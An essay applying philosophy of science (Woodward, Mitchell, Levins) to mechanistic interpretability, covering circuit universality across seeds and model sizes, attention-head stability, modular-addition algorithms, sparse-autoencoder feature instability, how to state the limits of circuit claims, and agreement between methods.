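Hitchcock and Woodward ask how well a generalization explains an outcome in one system, while Trott asks what a researcher may infer about systems nobody has examined. A generalization's scope matters for Trott's question even if it adds nothing to the explanation.

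A middle position is that seeds and sizes can matter for depth if we change the outcome to be explained. If we ask why GPT-2 small answered "Mary", its weights are fixed, and other seeds matter only for scope. We could instead ask why training produced a network with Name Movers. The system is then the training process, and its variables include the seed, the optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights), the model size and the amount of data. Retraining with a different value for one of these variables is an intervention.

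Hitchcock and Woodward allow explanations like this. They agree with David Lewis that we can extend an explanation back to earlier causes, for instance by asking why the plant received that much water. An account of training could also explain a circuit the way Newton's laws explain Galileo's, by showing which circuit would have formed under other settings.

By this standard, finding the same mechanism across seeds is not enough to show that an account of training is deep. If the account predicts the same mechanism for every seed, changing the seed is not a testing intervention. Finding the mechanism in fifty retrained models would show that the seed is a background condition that doesn't affect it. A deeper account would also predict how the mechanism changes when someone alters a setting it depends on.

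### What counts as the same circuit?

A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so nobody should expect head 9.9 to be a Name Mover in every network with GPT-2's design. Trott proposes five axes on which components of two networks can correspond:

- **Functional:** they do the same thing
- **Positional:** they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth
- **Developmental:** they emerge at a similar point in training
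- **Relational:** they interact with other components in the same way
- **Configurational:** they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations

Induction heads in different models correspond on at least four of these axes. They do the same job in models of many sizes, emerge at similar times, work with heads that attend to the previous token, and tend to appear at similar relative depths. Trott regards only the functional axis as strictly necessary for calling two circuits the same. Agreement on the other axes makes it more convincing that the circuits are the same, and disagreement can also be informative, particularly if it coincides with a known difference between the models.

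### Different heads, the same algorithm

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through training on 300 billion tokens. The models were all trained on the same data, and each has 154 saved checkpoints. At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG to look for the smallest circuit with at least 80% of the model's performance. The tasks were indirect object identification, Greater-Than, subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name.

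Name Movers appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes, during or just before the point at which the models learned the indirect object task. But individual heads did not always keep their roles. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a Name Mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the main successor head, a head that raises the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost that role late in training, just as head 11.0 took it on. The model's performance remained steady throughout.

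To find out whether the algorithm had changed as well, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each step ran through heads with the expected role. For the step in which S-Inhibition Heads direct the Name Movers, the measure is

share = (effect of ablating the S-Inhibition Heads' input to the Name Movers) / (effect of ablating all earlier heads' input to them)

If the first ablation lowers the logit difference by 1.4 and the second by 2.0, the share is 70%. Once the circuit had formed, the shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. The shares did not change dramatically when heads swapped roles, and were also high in the larger models.

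The roles and the connections between them therefore stay the same, but the heads that fill those roles change. Someone who began monitoring head 4.6 at 10 billion tokens would have been monitoring the wrong head by 40 billion.

The account may also omit contributions from other heads, since the shares are only 50% to 70%. Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm on only one task and one family of models, and they think it very possible that harder tasks with more solutions would show different trends.

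Even on this task, the models differ in some details. Pythia-160M's circuit has no Duplicate Token Heads, unlike the circuits of the larger models. In GPT-2 small, Negative Name Movers lower the correct name's score, but similar heads in Pythia lower the wrong name's score and so help with the task. Tigges and colleagues attribute this difference to the heads' input, because in Pythia both names already have high scores at that point and the heads lower the one that occurs more often. A description such as "this head lowers a repeated word that the model is about to predict" can therefore hold in both families even though the heads have opposite effects on the answer.

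Larger models had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit was between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the task. This doesn't show that larger models use more elaborate algorithms, since they have more components overall.

The set of components also changed less from checkpoint to checkpoint in larger models, although the pronoun circuit sometimes changed significantly even late in training. Méloux and colleagues found more change in larger models, but they resampled the data while keeping each model fixed, so the results needn't conflict.

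### Consistent in time, less so in position

Each size in that study had only one training run, so its results don't separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed. Trott used nine seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), which gave him 36 networks. He studied a very simple kind of head, one that attends to the token immediately before the current one. He gave each head the score

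R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

where A(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j and n is the number of tokens in the sentence. A score of 0.8 means that the head gives the preceding token 80% of its attention on average.

At every model size, a high-scoring head tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve accounted for 95% of the variation in the highest score across all the networks and checkpoints. In larger models, such heads emerged slightly earlier, and their scores rose more steeply and reached higher values. This is a modest example of what the middle position requires, because it relates the outcome to a training variable.

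The position of these heads was less consistent. In the smallest model they tended to emerge in either layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and their relative depth varied even more across model sizes.

The 95% figure may be less impressive than it sounds, because a single curve will fit any score well if it starts low in every network and rises once at about the same time. When Trott measured attention differently, the results on timing held up but those on position did not. He also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output, so even the functional axis remains partly unresolved.

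In another small study, *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) found similar development across seeds. They trained a two-layer model with 3 million parameters from four seeds. For each head, they estimated how small changes to its weights would affect the prediction of particular tokens, and plotted tokens with similar results close together. Spaces, numbers, word endings and repeated sequences appeared in similar parts of the plot for every seed, and the plots developed similarly during training. Comparing plots is a rather subjective test, but it covers the model's heads together rather than just one kind.

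Heads that appear to have the same function in models of different sizes can also differ in their range of invariance. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) found heads in Pythia models with 14 million and 410 million parameters that help determine the meaning of an ambiguous word, as when "lamb" attends to "marinated" in "marinated lamb". They tested these heads by separating the two words with a phrase like "kind of", or by replacing the adjective with a verb that settled the meaning. These changes disrupted the heads in the smaller model, but several in the larger model still attended to the relevant word.

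Unlike N1 and N2, which differed in scope but had the same invariance, these heads share a description on the original sentences but differ in how far it holds. A researcher who found the head in the small model and then confirmed that it was also in the large one would still need to repeat the tests of its range.

### Retraining the same model up to 50 times

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured the effect of the seed more systematically. They trained 26 configurations of GPT-like models with 2 to 12 layers and up to 124 million parameters. They trained each configuration 50 times with different seeds, or 5 times for those with 12 layers. For a head h in one of N networks, they define stability as

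S_h = (1 / (N − 1)) Σₙ maxⱼ [average over prompts of cos(A_h, Aₙⱼ)]

where n runs over the other networks, j over the heads in the same layer of network n, and each A is a head's matrix of attention weights on a prompt. In words, they find the most similar head in each other network and average the similarities. If the best matches in two other networks score 0.9 and 0.7, the head's stability is 0.8. Because any head in the layer may be the match, the arbitrary numbering doesn't matter.

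Heads in the early and late layers were the most stable. In one eight-layer model, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. Allowing heads to match those in other layers raised the scores only slightly. Heads in the middle layers were both the least stable and the least similar to others in their own layer.

Even quite different heads have a fairly high cosine similarity, because attention weights are never negative. For example, if one head gives two tokens 90% and 10% of its attention and another gives them 50% each, the similarity is 0.78. A stability of 0.70 therefore does not mean that 70% of a head's behaviour recurs. Stability also falls sharply as prompts get longer, so the figures are mainly useful for comparing layers or models on the same prompts. Two heads can also attend to the same token but copy different information from it.

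The most useful result for an account of training is that changing the optimizer can increase stability. Bali and colleagues found that layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, so they trained matching sets of models with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer that also shrinks the weights a little at every step. Stability rose clearly in the models with 8 and 12 layers and in all those without MLPs, while the models predicted text about as well as before. AdamW also reduced the size of the heads' outputs, as expected if large weights contribute to instability.

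Here the experimenters changed a training variable, and the outcome changed in the direction they had predicted. A developer who wants circuits that survive retraining could use this result, but could not learn how to make a head recur more often just from finding that it recurred in 40 of 50 networks.

Bali and colleagues suggest that the heads most critical to performance may be the hardest to replicate, because unstable heads seemed to matter relatively more in deeper layers. They acknowledge that the supporting correlations are small and noisy. They also report that the residual stream is more stable than the heads that write to it, but they measured its stability with a different, rotation-invariant statistic, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable.

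Most of these models were trained on only 2 billion tokens, about the point at which Trott's heads were emerging in Pythia. Some of the instability might therefore have disappeared with longer training. Short training probably doesn't explain all of it, because the 12-layer models were trained on 9 billion tokens and were also least stable near the middle.

### One task, several solutions

The studies of language models leave it unclear how different two solutions to the same task can be. Researchers can answer this question more precisely with small networks trained on a single mathematical task.

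Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine symmetries and other operations that form a mathematical group. In their main example, the inputs are two of the 120 ways to reorder five objects, and the network has to name the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. The networks use representations, which assign a matrix to every reordering so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the reorderings. The algorithm is:

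1. Convert the inputs a and b to matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of ρ(abc⁻¹), which is highest when c is ab.

The simplest useful representation gives each reordering one number, 1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Two odd reorderings combine to give an even one, just as −1 × −1 is 1. Knowing whether the answer is even or odd still leaves 60 candidates, so the network also needs a representation with larger matrices, and several would work.

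All the networks used this algorithm, across all seven groups and both network designs. But across 50 seeds, networks trained on the reorderings differed in which representations they learned and how many. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality: the networks share principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. Strong universality did not hold, since it would require the same features and circuits in every network.

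The difference affects the results of interventions. In the main network, removing the component for one four-dimensional representation raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, while removing the component for odd and even raised it only to 0.0009. Knowing the shared algorithm is not enough to predict these results, because a network that had learned other representations would respond differently.

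Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to prefer simpler representations, but found only a tendency to do so. Researchers know how often each representation occurs, but not which one a given seed will produce, so the seed currently explains little about the choice. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to predict the learned features from the starting weights, which would make the seed an informative variable rather than an arbitrary label.

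In another case researchers do know some of the conditions. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59, which works like adding hours on a clock with 59 hours. Many of the networks placed the numbers on circles but then used one of two algorithms. The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points and works out which slice of the circle the average falls in. With a, b and c for the inputs and a candidate answer, and w for the angle between successive numbers, the scores are:

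| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Score for answer c | cos(w(a + b − c)) | \|cos(w(a − b)/2)\| × cos(w(a + b − c)) |
| Does the right answer's score depend on a − b? | no | yes |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 100% | 91.4% |

The Pizza score has an extra factor because the algorithm can't tell apart the sums of pairs that lie opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs average to the centre. Networks make up for this by using several circles on which the numbers have different spacings.

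Both kinds of network reach perfect accuracy when fully trained, so they give the same answers on ordinary inputs. Their scores differ, however, and so do their answers once a researcher removes some of the circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, it failed on all pairs with certain values of a − b, as the formula implies. The accuracy of a Clock network didn't depend on a − b.

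Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the normal attention pattern the network could use, from none (every token gets equal weight) to all of it. Networks with little attention mostly learned Pizza and those with more mostly learned Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary. In wider networks, the boundary came at a higher level of attention. They suggest that Clock needs attention to multiply its inputs, and that widening a network helps the other layers more than it helps attention.

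This result comes closest to a deep explanation of why a network has its mechanism. It identifies two training settings and predicts which algorithm will form when they change. Its range is limited, though, because only about 34% of one-layer networks had fully circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers did. The remaining networks solved the task in other ways that Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail.

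*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are both versions of a more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us recover a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, one group of neurons favours numbers spaced roughly four apart, other groups favour other spacings, and all the groups support the right answer.

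If this is correct, a mechanism that varies between networks at one level of description is the same at a more abstract level. But the abstract description applies to both kinds of network because it omits the difference between their algorithms, so we can use it to answer fewer what-if questions about either kind. For example, it doesn't imply that a Pizza network with one circle will fail when a and b are opposite.

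### Features that depend on the seed

The sparse autoencoders that researchers use to extract features have their own random seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the autoencoder's seed. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. The popular TopK design was more sensitive to the seed than an older design.

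Since the language model was the same each time, this instability can't come from its mechanisms. Circuits change similarly when researchers alter the settings used to discover them. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

Subspaces, or sets of directions, seem to recur across seeds even when individual features do not. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) estimated the probability that each feature would reappear in an independently trained autoencoder. The features likely to reappear carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict text. The unstable features had little effect individually and responded mostly to rare details of wording, but groups of them reflected subspaces that recurred across seeds.

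For example, one autoencoder might describe a plane with a horizontal and a vertical direction, and another with the two diagonals. Each direction has a similarity of only 0.71 to its nearest counterpart, so a researcher with a strict threshold would find no shared features, even though both pairs span the same plane. A claim about the plane would be true whichever autoencoder the researcher used, but a claim that the model uses the horizontal direction would need support from an intervention.

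*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that networks trained from different random seeds, from a two-layer transformer to Pythia-70M, learn the same features up to a rotation of the residual stream. If so, once researchers have corrected for the rotation, tools that use activations should transfer between seeds better than tools that use weights.

Using a rotation to match a few nearly perpendicular features between two networks would prove little, because a rotation can move any set of perpendicular directions onto any other set of the same size. It would be stronger evidence if a rotation fitted to some features also matched features that weren't used to fit it.

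### Which level of description recurs?

| Change | What stayed similar | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| Longer training (Tigges and colleagues) | roles, and the algorithm for indirect objects | which heads had the roles |
| Seed (Trott) | when preceding-token heads emerged | which layer they were in |
| Seed (Bali and colleagues) | attention in early and late layers | attention in middle layers |
| Seed (Chughtai and colleagues) | the general algorithm | the representations |
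| Attention and width (Zhong and colleagues) | accuracy, often the circular embeddings | Clock or Pizza |
| Autoencoder seed (Gerasimov and colleagues) | subspaces, and the more important features | many individual features |

More abstract descriptions of a mechanism usually recur across more networks, partly because any two networks that share the details also share whatever follows from them. At the most abstract level, every successful network "solves the task", so a claim of universality is interesting only to the extent that it rules out ways networks could differ. Editing a network requires knowing the specific heads or directions involved, but the roles and when they usually emerge may be enough to decide where to look in a new network.

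*What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two code models on two languages. Both models had dedicated circuitry for the same concepts, but they processed those concepts in different layers, and the circuits built up differently. With only two models, the study could not show whether the differences came from the data, the design or the starting weights. That would require varying one of these at a time.

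Comparing mechanisms across seeds is expensive for large models, and developers rarely release several seeds. Trott notes that the available models reflect research and commercial interests, so they are not a representative sample of possible models. Researchers could try to extrapolate from small models, but studies have found different trends with size. Trott found that the timing of heads was more similar between larger models, and Tigges and colleagues found steadier circuits in them. However, Bali and colleagues found that attention heads in the middle layers differed more between seeds as models got deeper.

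## How should the limits of an interpretability claim be stated?

The indirect object circuit overshoots when a prompt repeats both names, and other trained networks may use different heads for the same roles. A researcher could write these exceptions into the account, or leave the account as it is and record separately where it has held. Woodward prefers the separate record, and his reasons apply to circuits as well as to physics.

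### Generalizations with exceptions

Woodward points out that most known laws of physics have exceptions, as generalizations in biology and economics do. Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism break down at scales where quantum effects matter, and physicists used them to explain phenomena long before anyone knew where they fail.

He contrasts two ways of handling exceptions, where G is a generalization and D the domain in which it holds:

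- **Exception incorporation:** "Whenever a case is in D, G holds."
- **Independent specification:** G as it stands, with a separate statement that it is invariant within D and breaks down outside.

Writing D into G only adds a proviso, which doesn't make an explanation deeper. In Woodward's example, physicists expect Einstein's equations for gravity to fail below an extremely small distance, the Planck length. Adding the condition "above the Planck length" might remove the equations' exceptions, but they would explain the sun's bending of starlight no better, because the condition, unlike the sun's mass, isn't a cause of the bending.

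If D is stated separately from G, someone explaining a case with G needs to know that the case lies within D, but not exactly where D ends. If D is part of the generalization, anyone unsure of its boundaries can't state the generalization properly. Vagueness is also a bigger problem when the condition is part of the generalization. "In suitable conditions, the model outputs the name that occurs once" has no definite content, whereas a domain with blurred edges can still clearly include a particular prompt.

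In biology, Mendel's law of segregation implies that each gene of a pair ends up in half of an organism's reproductive cells. A gene variant that causes taillessness in house mice breaks this rule. The law doesn't specify where such violations occur, so biologists often have to check population by population. Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, adds that violations in one population do not undermine explanations of another that follows the law, because those explanations depend on how their own population would respond if its gene frequencies changed. By the same reasoning, if an account of GPT-2 small fails in Pythia, it can still be correct for GPT-2 small.

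Woodward also distinguishes an exception to a generalization from a case to which it doesn't apply. The three-step rule doesn't apply to prompts that repeat both names, since it gives no answer for them. The claim that the output hardly depends on the omitted edges does apply to those prompts, and is false for them. Writing only "fails on repeated names" would obscure this difference.

### How long the conditions last

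In *Dimensions of Scientific Law*, the philosopher of biology Sandra Mitchell (2000) proposes replacing the division into laws and accidents with several scales, and she judges generalizations by their use. Scientists need claims that they can apply beyond a particular experiment. These claims need not be universal, and they can differ in stability, strength and abstraction. By stability, she means roughly how far a generalization depends on conditions that stay the same across space and time. Mendel's laws are less stable than the conservation of mass-energy, but more stable than a truth about the coins in someone's pocket.

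Woodward objects that a single continuum makes the coins look slightly explanatory, when they explain nothing. Lange (1999) argues in *Laws, Counterfactuals, Stability, and Degrees of Lawhood* that there is no continuum and that a law's invariance differs in kind from an accident's. Interpretability researchers can probably ignore this dispute, since nobody claims that circuits are laws of nature.

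Mitchell's notion of stability is still useful for stating limits, because it gives a reason for a claim to name the exact version of the model. Anyone who has downloaded GPT-2 small can keep the same weights indefinitely. If a company retrains its chatbot every month, an account of the January version may be just as invariant as an account of GPT-2 small but out of date by February.

### Estimand, interventions and alternatives

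A record of where a claim holds is useful only if readers know what the claim is. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that words such as "mechanism" and "circuit" refer to different quantities in different papers. They ask researchers to specify three things:

- **The estimand:** the exact quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it, such as the average change in a model's refusal rate
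- **The intervention class:** the manipulations that the claim covers
- **The equivalence class:** the hypotheses that the available evidence can't tell apart

Someone who has tested the toy network only with the gate at 1 and X up to 10 can't distinguish the linear, piecewise and full rules, so for them the three belong to one equivalence class. This doesn't matter if the estimand is Y at X = 7, where the rules give the same value. At X = 12 their values differ, so the evidence doesn't settle the answer. Statisticians would say the evidence identifies Y at X = 7 but not at X = 12.

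Which hypotheses are equivalent depends on what the researcher can do. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetized and one not. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, but testing them with a magnet does. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in a researcher's texts, a method may recover a mixture of the two, and more texts of the same kind won't separate them.

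Different classes of intervention on the same target can give different results. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) describes experiments on a brain region in zebra finches. Temporarily silencing the region disrupts the birds' song immediately, but the birds recover after permanent damage to it. The claim "this region is necessary for singing" is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies the intervention and when they measured the result.

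### Three questions about refusal

Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and evidence for one level isn't enough to answer questions at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the levels with refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request. Let h be the representation at some layer and y the outcome, either refusal or compliance.

| Level | Question | What an answer supports |
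|---|---|---|
| Association: p(y \| h) | Can we predict refusal from h? | Information about refusal is present at this layer |
| Intervention: p(y \| do(h = h′)) | Does setting h to h′ change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual: y with h set to h′, for one observed prompt | Would the model have refused this prompt if h had been h′? | The change would have caused refusal on this run |

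A positive answer to the first question doesn't show that the model computes refusal at this layer, because the layer may only hold a by-product of earlier processing. An intervention can rule out this possibility, but it doesn't show that the layer is the only refusal mechanism or that the effect extends to new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals).

An average effect doesn't show what happened on each prompt. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 harmful prompts, and 60 after an intervention. It may still refuse the original 20 along with 40 more, or it may now comply with those 20 and refuse 60 others. Someone who wants to know whether the intervention would have stopped a particular jailbreak needs the result for that prompt.

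Joshi and colleagues say that ordinary patching doesn't fully answer counterfactual questions, because these require a structural model of what else would have stayed the same. This seems too strict for questions about activations, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the patch. If the random sampling of words is fixed, the network's arithmetic is the structural model. Their caution seems better suited to questions about concepts, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognized the request as harmful. It isn't obvious which activations should change in that case. They list the relation between patching and counterfactuals as an open research question.

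One study compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of cases, the wording could suggest a higher level of claim than the method supported. A common example was saying that a model "encodes" something after showing only that an outside classifier could predict it. The figure falls to 47% if the phrase "the circuit" and a few conventional verbs don't count as overstatements. Both figures are rough estimates because language models classified the claims and agreed only moderately, and because hedged claims such as "may encode" counted the same as unhedged ones. The comparison concerned wording, so a claim could count as overstated even if the experiment behind it was sound.

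### Carrying a result to new conditions

When can someone apply a measured effect to a different set of prompts? Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of this problem, called transportability. In the simplest case, the new setting differs only in how common each kind of prompt is, and

effect in new setting = sum over kinds of (effect on that kind × its share in the new setting)

Suppose an intervention raises the refusal rate by 60 percentage points on plainly worded requests and by 10 on requests presented as fiction. If 90% of the test prompts are plainly worded and the rest are presented as fiction, the average effect is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10, or 55 points. If only half of users' harmful requests are plainly worded and the other half are presented as fiction, the expected effect is 35 points.

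This calculation assumes that the effect on each kind of prompt is invariant and that the researcher has measured every kind. If someone starts writing harmful requests in code, and the researcher has not measured the effect on such requests, the sum is missing a figure. A statement of limits should therefore name the factors that the researcher expects to change the effect and give separate results for each, because readers cannot adjust an average over a mixed test set for a different mix of prompts.

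According to Joshi and colleagues, untested assumptions of this kind cause some failures of model editing, where a corrected fact reverts when someone rewords the question. They leave to future work whether researchers could use transportability to predict such failures before making an edit.

### The level of the claim

A claim's limits can also depend on its level of abstraction. Hu and colleagues draw five principles about inferring mechanisms from the history of neuroscience. They add a preliminary principle that every inference depends on the choice of measurement.

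1. Treat the choice of neurons, features, circuits or larger patterns as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the network uses.
3. Distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does.
4. Distinguish what the components do from how they depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays invariant across conditions, and reconsider the choice made in step 1.

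An experiment on mice illustrates the fourth principle. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in a motor area are active on both sides of the brain. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the pattern didn't recover before the waiting period ended. Either side can therefore maintain the plan for the movement, and the connection between them lets one restore the other. Silencing only one side might have suggested that the silenced side was unimportant.

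The fifth principle is the most relevant to limits. Hu and colleagues cite the finding that circuits in Pythia kept the same algorithm across checkpoints while the heads that implemented it changed. The claims "Head 4.6 is a Name Mover" and "some heads copy the right name" therefore need separate domains. Testing the general claim at many checkpoints does not show that the claim about head 4.6 holds at all of them.

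Hu and colleagues recommend returning to these questions as evidence comes in. They don't specify how stable a pattern has to be or how to weigh stability against detail, both of which depend on what the claim is for.

### Explanations of single prompts

Some researchers limit their explanations to one prompt from the start. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from their company, Anthropic. They drew attribution graphs, in which the nodes are features active on a prompt and the edges are the influences between them. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains that researchers trace these influences in a replacement model, where a more interpretable component replaces the MLPs and is trained to imitate them.

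*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* presents its attribution graphs as tracing only part of the computation for a specific prompt. It treats them as a source of hypotheses, which researchers then test and refine with perturbation experiments.

An explanation of one prompt can still have a range of invariance. At X = 4, a graph of the toy network would omit the 500 silent units. It would correctly predict the effect of switching off one of the units shown, but not the value of Y at X = 12. Likewise, an attribution graph may hold under many changes to its features while the prompt stays fixed, but this doesn't show how far it holds when the prompt changes. A statement of the graph's limits should specify the prompt, the replacement model, and the perturbations whose effects researchers confirmed in the original model.

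Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, points out that the same prompt in three languages produced similar circuits. This suggests that an explanation of one prompt may also apply to its translations, though not necessarily to other prompts. The original graphs did not explain why attention heads attend where they do. Anthropic researchers Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later added this information in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. This makes the graph of a single prompt more complete, but does not make it apply to more prompts.

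To explain how a model performs a task, researchers have to combine explanations of its behavior on many single prompts. Li and Subramani's majority rule can hide that the model uses a different mechanism on some prompts. Franco and colleagues' clusters preserve that information, but a researcher still needs a way to assign new prompts to them.

### A statement for the indirect object circuit

Here is how a statement of limits might look for Wang and colleagues' circuit, using results already described.

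| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | The 26 heads, with the MLPs intact, reproduce the full model's average preference for the right name |
| Model and checkpoint | GPT-2 small, with the weights that OpenAI released in 2019 |
| Prompts | English sentences that introduce two people, repeat one of the names and break off before the other |
| Interventions | Replacing the activations on all other paths between heads with averages from similar sentences about three unrelated names |
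| Metric | Average logit difference between the right name and the repeated one |
| Tolerance | Within 15% of the full model's value |
| Results | 3.10 for the circuit and 3.56 for the model (13% low); 3.12 and 3.48 in Nainani and colleagues' repeat (10% low) |
| Known failures | 29% too high when the right name occurs twice, 159% too high when it occurs three times; gaps of up to 3.09 after removing the worst-chosen heads from both circuit and model |
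| Alternatives not ruled out | Other circuits that match equally well; different mechanisms depending on which name comes first |
| Not covered | Other seeds, training stages and models; the separate roles of the heads |

The 15% tolerance is only an illustration, and whether the circuit passes can depend on it. At 30%, the circuit would also pass on prompts where the right name occurs twice. It would also pass on those prompts with a tolerance of one logit, since it is off by only 0.60 logits. Anyone who chooses 15% now already knows the results, so the circuit's success on the original prompts is weaker evidence than if Wang and colleagues had set the tolerance in advance.

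Errors can cancel in an average, so a stricter statement would give the share of prompts on which the circuit's result is within 15% of the model's.

Claims about individual heads need to be stated separately, and Joshi and colleagues use head 9.6 as an example. If researchers replace the head's activation with one from a prompt with the names swapped and the model's answer changes, they can say that the head affects the answer under those conditions. They would have to rule out other paths before calling it the mechanism, and test whether the result transfers before extending it to all similar prompts.

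### Limits added after a failure

A critic could object that a table like this makes a claim impossible to refute. The circuit failed when the right name was repeated, so researchers listed that as a limit. If it fails on sentences about animals, they can list those too, until the claim covers only the cases where the circuit works.

Specifying a domain independently of the generalization doesn't solve this problem on its own, since a researcher can shrink the domain as easily as add a clause to the generalization. Scientists also often discover limits through failures. Woodward discusses rational choice theory, which explains behaviour by assuming that people pursue their preferences efficiently. It works fairly well for firms and party leaders, but has trouble explaining why people vote when one vote almost never decides an election. After reviewing such failures, the political scientists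 Donald Green and Ian Shapiro proposed that the theory should do well under five conditions, including high stakes and clear options. They called this list a conjecture and said further research might show parts of it to be wrong.

The stated limit of a generalization is itself an empirical claim. Researchers can test it if they can tell whether a case falls within the limit without first checking whether the generalization holds there. "The right name occurs only once" meets this condition because anyone can check it by reading the prompt. "Prompts that the model processes in the usual way" doesn't, unless researchers have an independent test for the usual way.

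The new domain also needs to be tested on new data. Suppose a circuit has a 50% chance of passing on each of 20 kinds of prompt, independent of the kind. On average, removing the kinds on which it failed leaves ten. If the researcher then tests the circuit on fresh prompts of those ten kinds, it will fail on about five of them.

It helps to give a reason for a limit, because the reason may lead to a testable prediction. For example, Nainani and colleagues' explanation of the overshoot implies that the circuit should favour the wrong name if a researcher keeps the other name's path instead. An unexplained exception for animals would lead to no such prediction.

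Researchers can always save a claim from refutation by making it more abstract or narrowing its domain, but either change makes the claim shallower. If a claim about a particular head fails, they can replace it with a claim about roles, and then with one about the algorithm. These replacements may be true, but researchers should still report that the original claim was false. They can also answer fewer what-if questions about particular heads with the more abstract claims. Similarly, a claim restricted to the prompts that researchers have already tested is little better than a table of results.

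Researchers could guard against this by publishing the domain, tolerance and expected failures before an experiment and letting someone else choose the prompts. Joshi and colleagues argue that their framework can show which changes in the data are likely to make a result fail, but they acknowledge that it still needs this kind of test, which they leave to future work.

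## Does agreement between methods make a mechanism more credible?

Testing a circuit on new prompts does little to reveal a flaw in the method, since the same flaw can affect every prompt. Researchers therefore often check a result with a second method. For example, they might patch an attention head and also train a probe, a classifier that predicts some property from the network's activations. If both methods identify the same head, the claim about it seems more credible, but how much more depends on whether both could be wrong for the same reason.

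### Independent lies

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning robustness analysis, and much of their discussion starts with the biologist Richard Levins. Every model of a population contains unrealistic simplifications, so a result may come from the simplifications rather than the biology. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) suggested building several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all give the same result, it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

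*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) extends the idea from models to objects and measurements. It opens with Charles Peirce's remark that reasoning should be like a cable, not a chain. A chain of five steps, each 90% likely to hold, has a 59% chance of holding. If a cable has five independent strands, each with a 50% chance of breaking, the chance that all five break is 3%.

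But agreement between methods makes a mechanism more credible only if the methods are independent. *Mathematical Robustness* (Corfield, 2008) discusses Jupiter's moons, whose existence was still disputed when Galileo invited astronomers to look through his telescope. A second telescope of the same design would have done little to settle the dispute, because its lenses could have produced the same spots of light.

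Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, object that agreement among models is a nonempirical form of confirmation that works only in unusual circumstances. A result that all the models share must be true if one of them is known to be true, but it may be false if every model is false. Michael Weisberg replies in *Robustness Analysis* (2006) that a robust theorem can have some confirmation without direct evidence for it. However, *Derivational Robustness and Independence* points out that varying one assumption shows only that the result doesn't need that assumption. The result could still come from another false assumption that all the models share.

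Interpretability researchers usually experiment on the network itself, so Orzack and Sober's objection doesn't apply directly. However, Woodward (2006) warns in *Some varieties of robustness* that people use "robustness" to mean several different things, and that a reason to value one may not be a reason to value another.

| Kind of robustness | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Inferential | a conclusion from given data | the assumptions of the analysis |
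| Derivational | a result derived from models | the models' simplifications |
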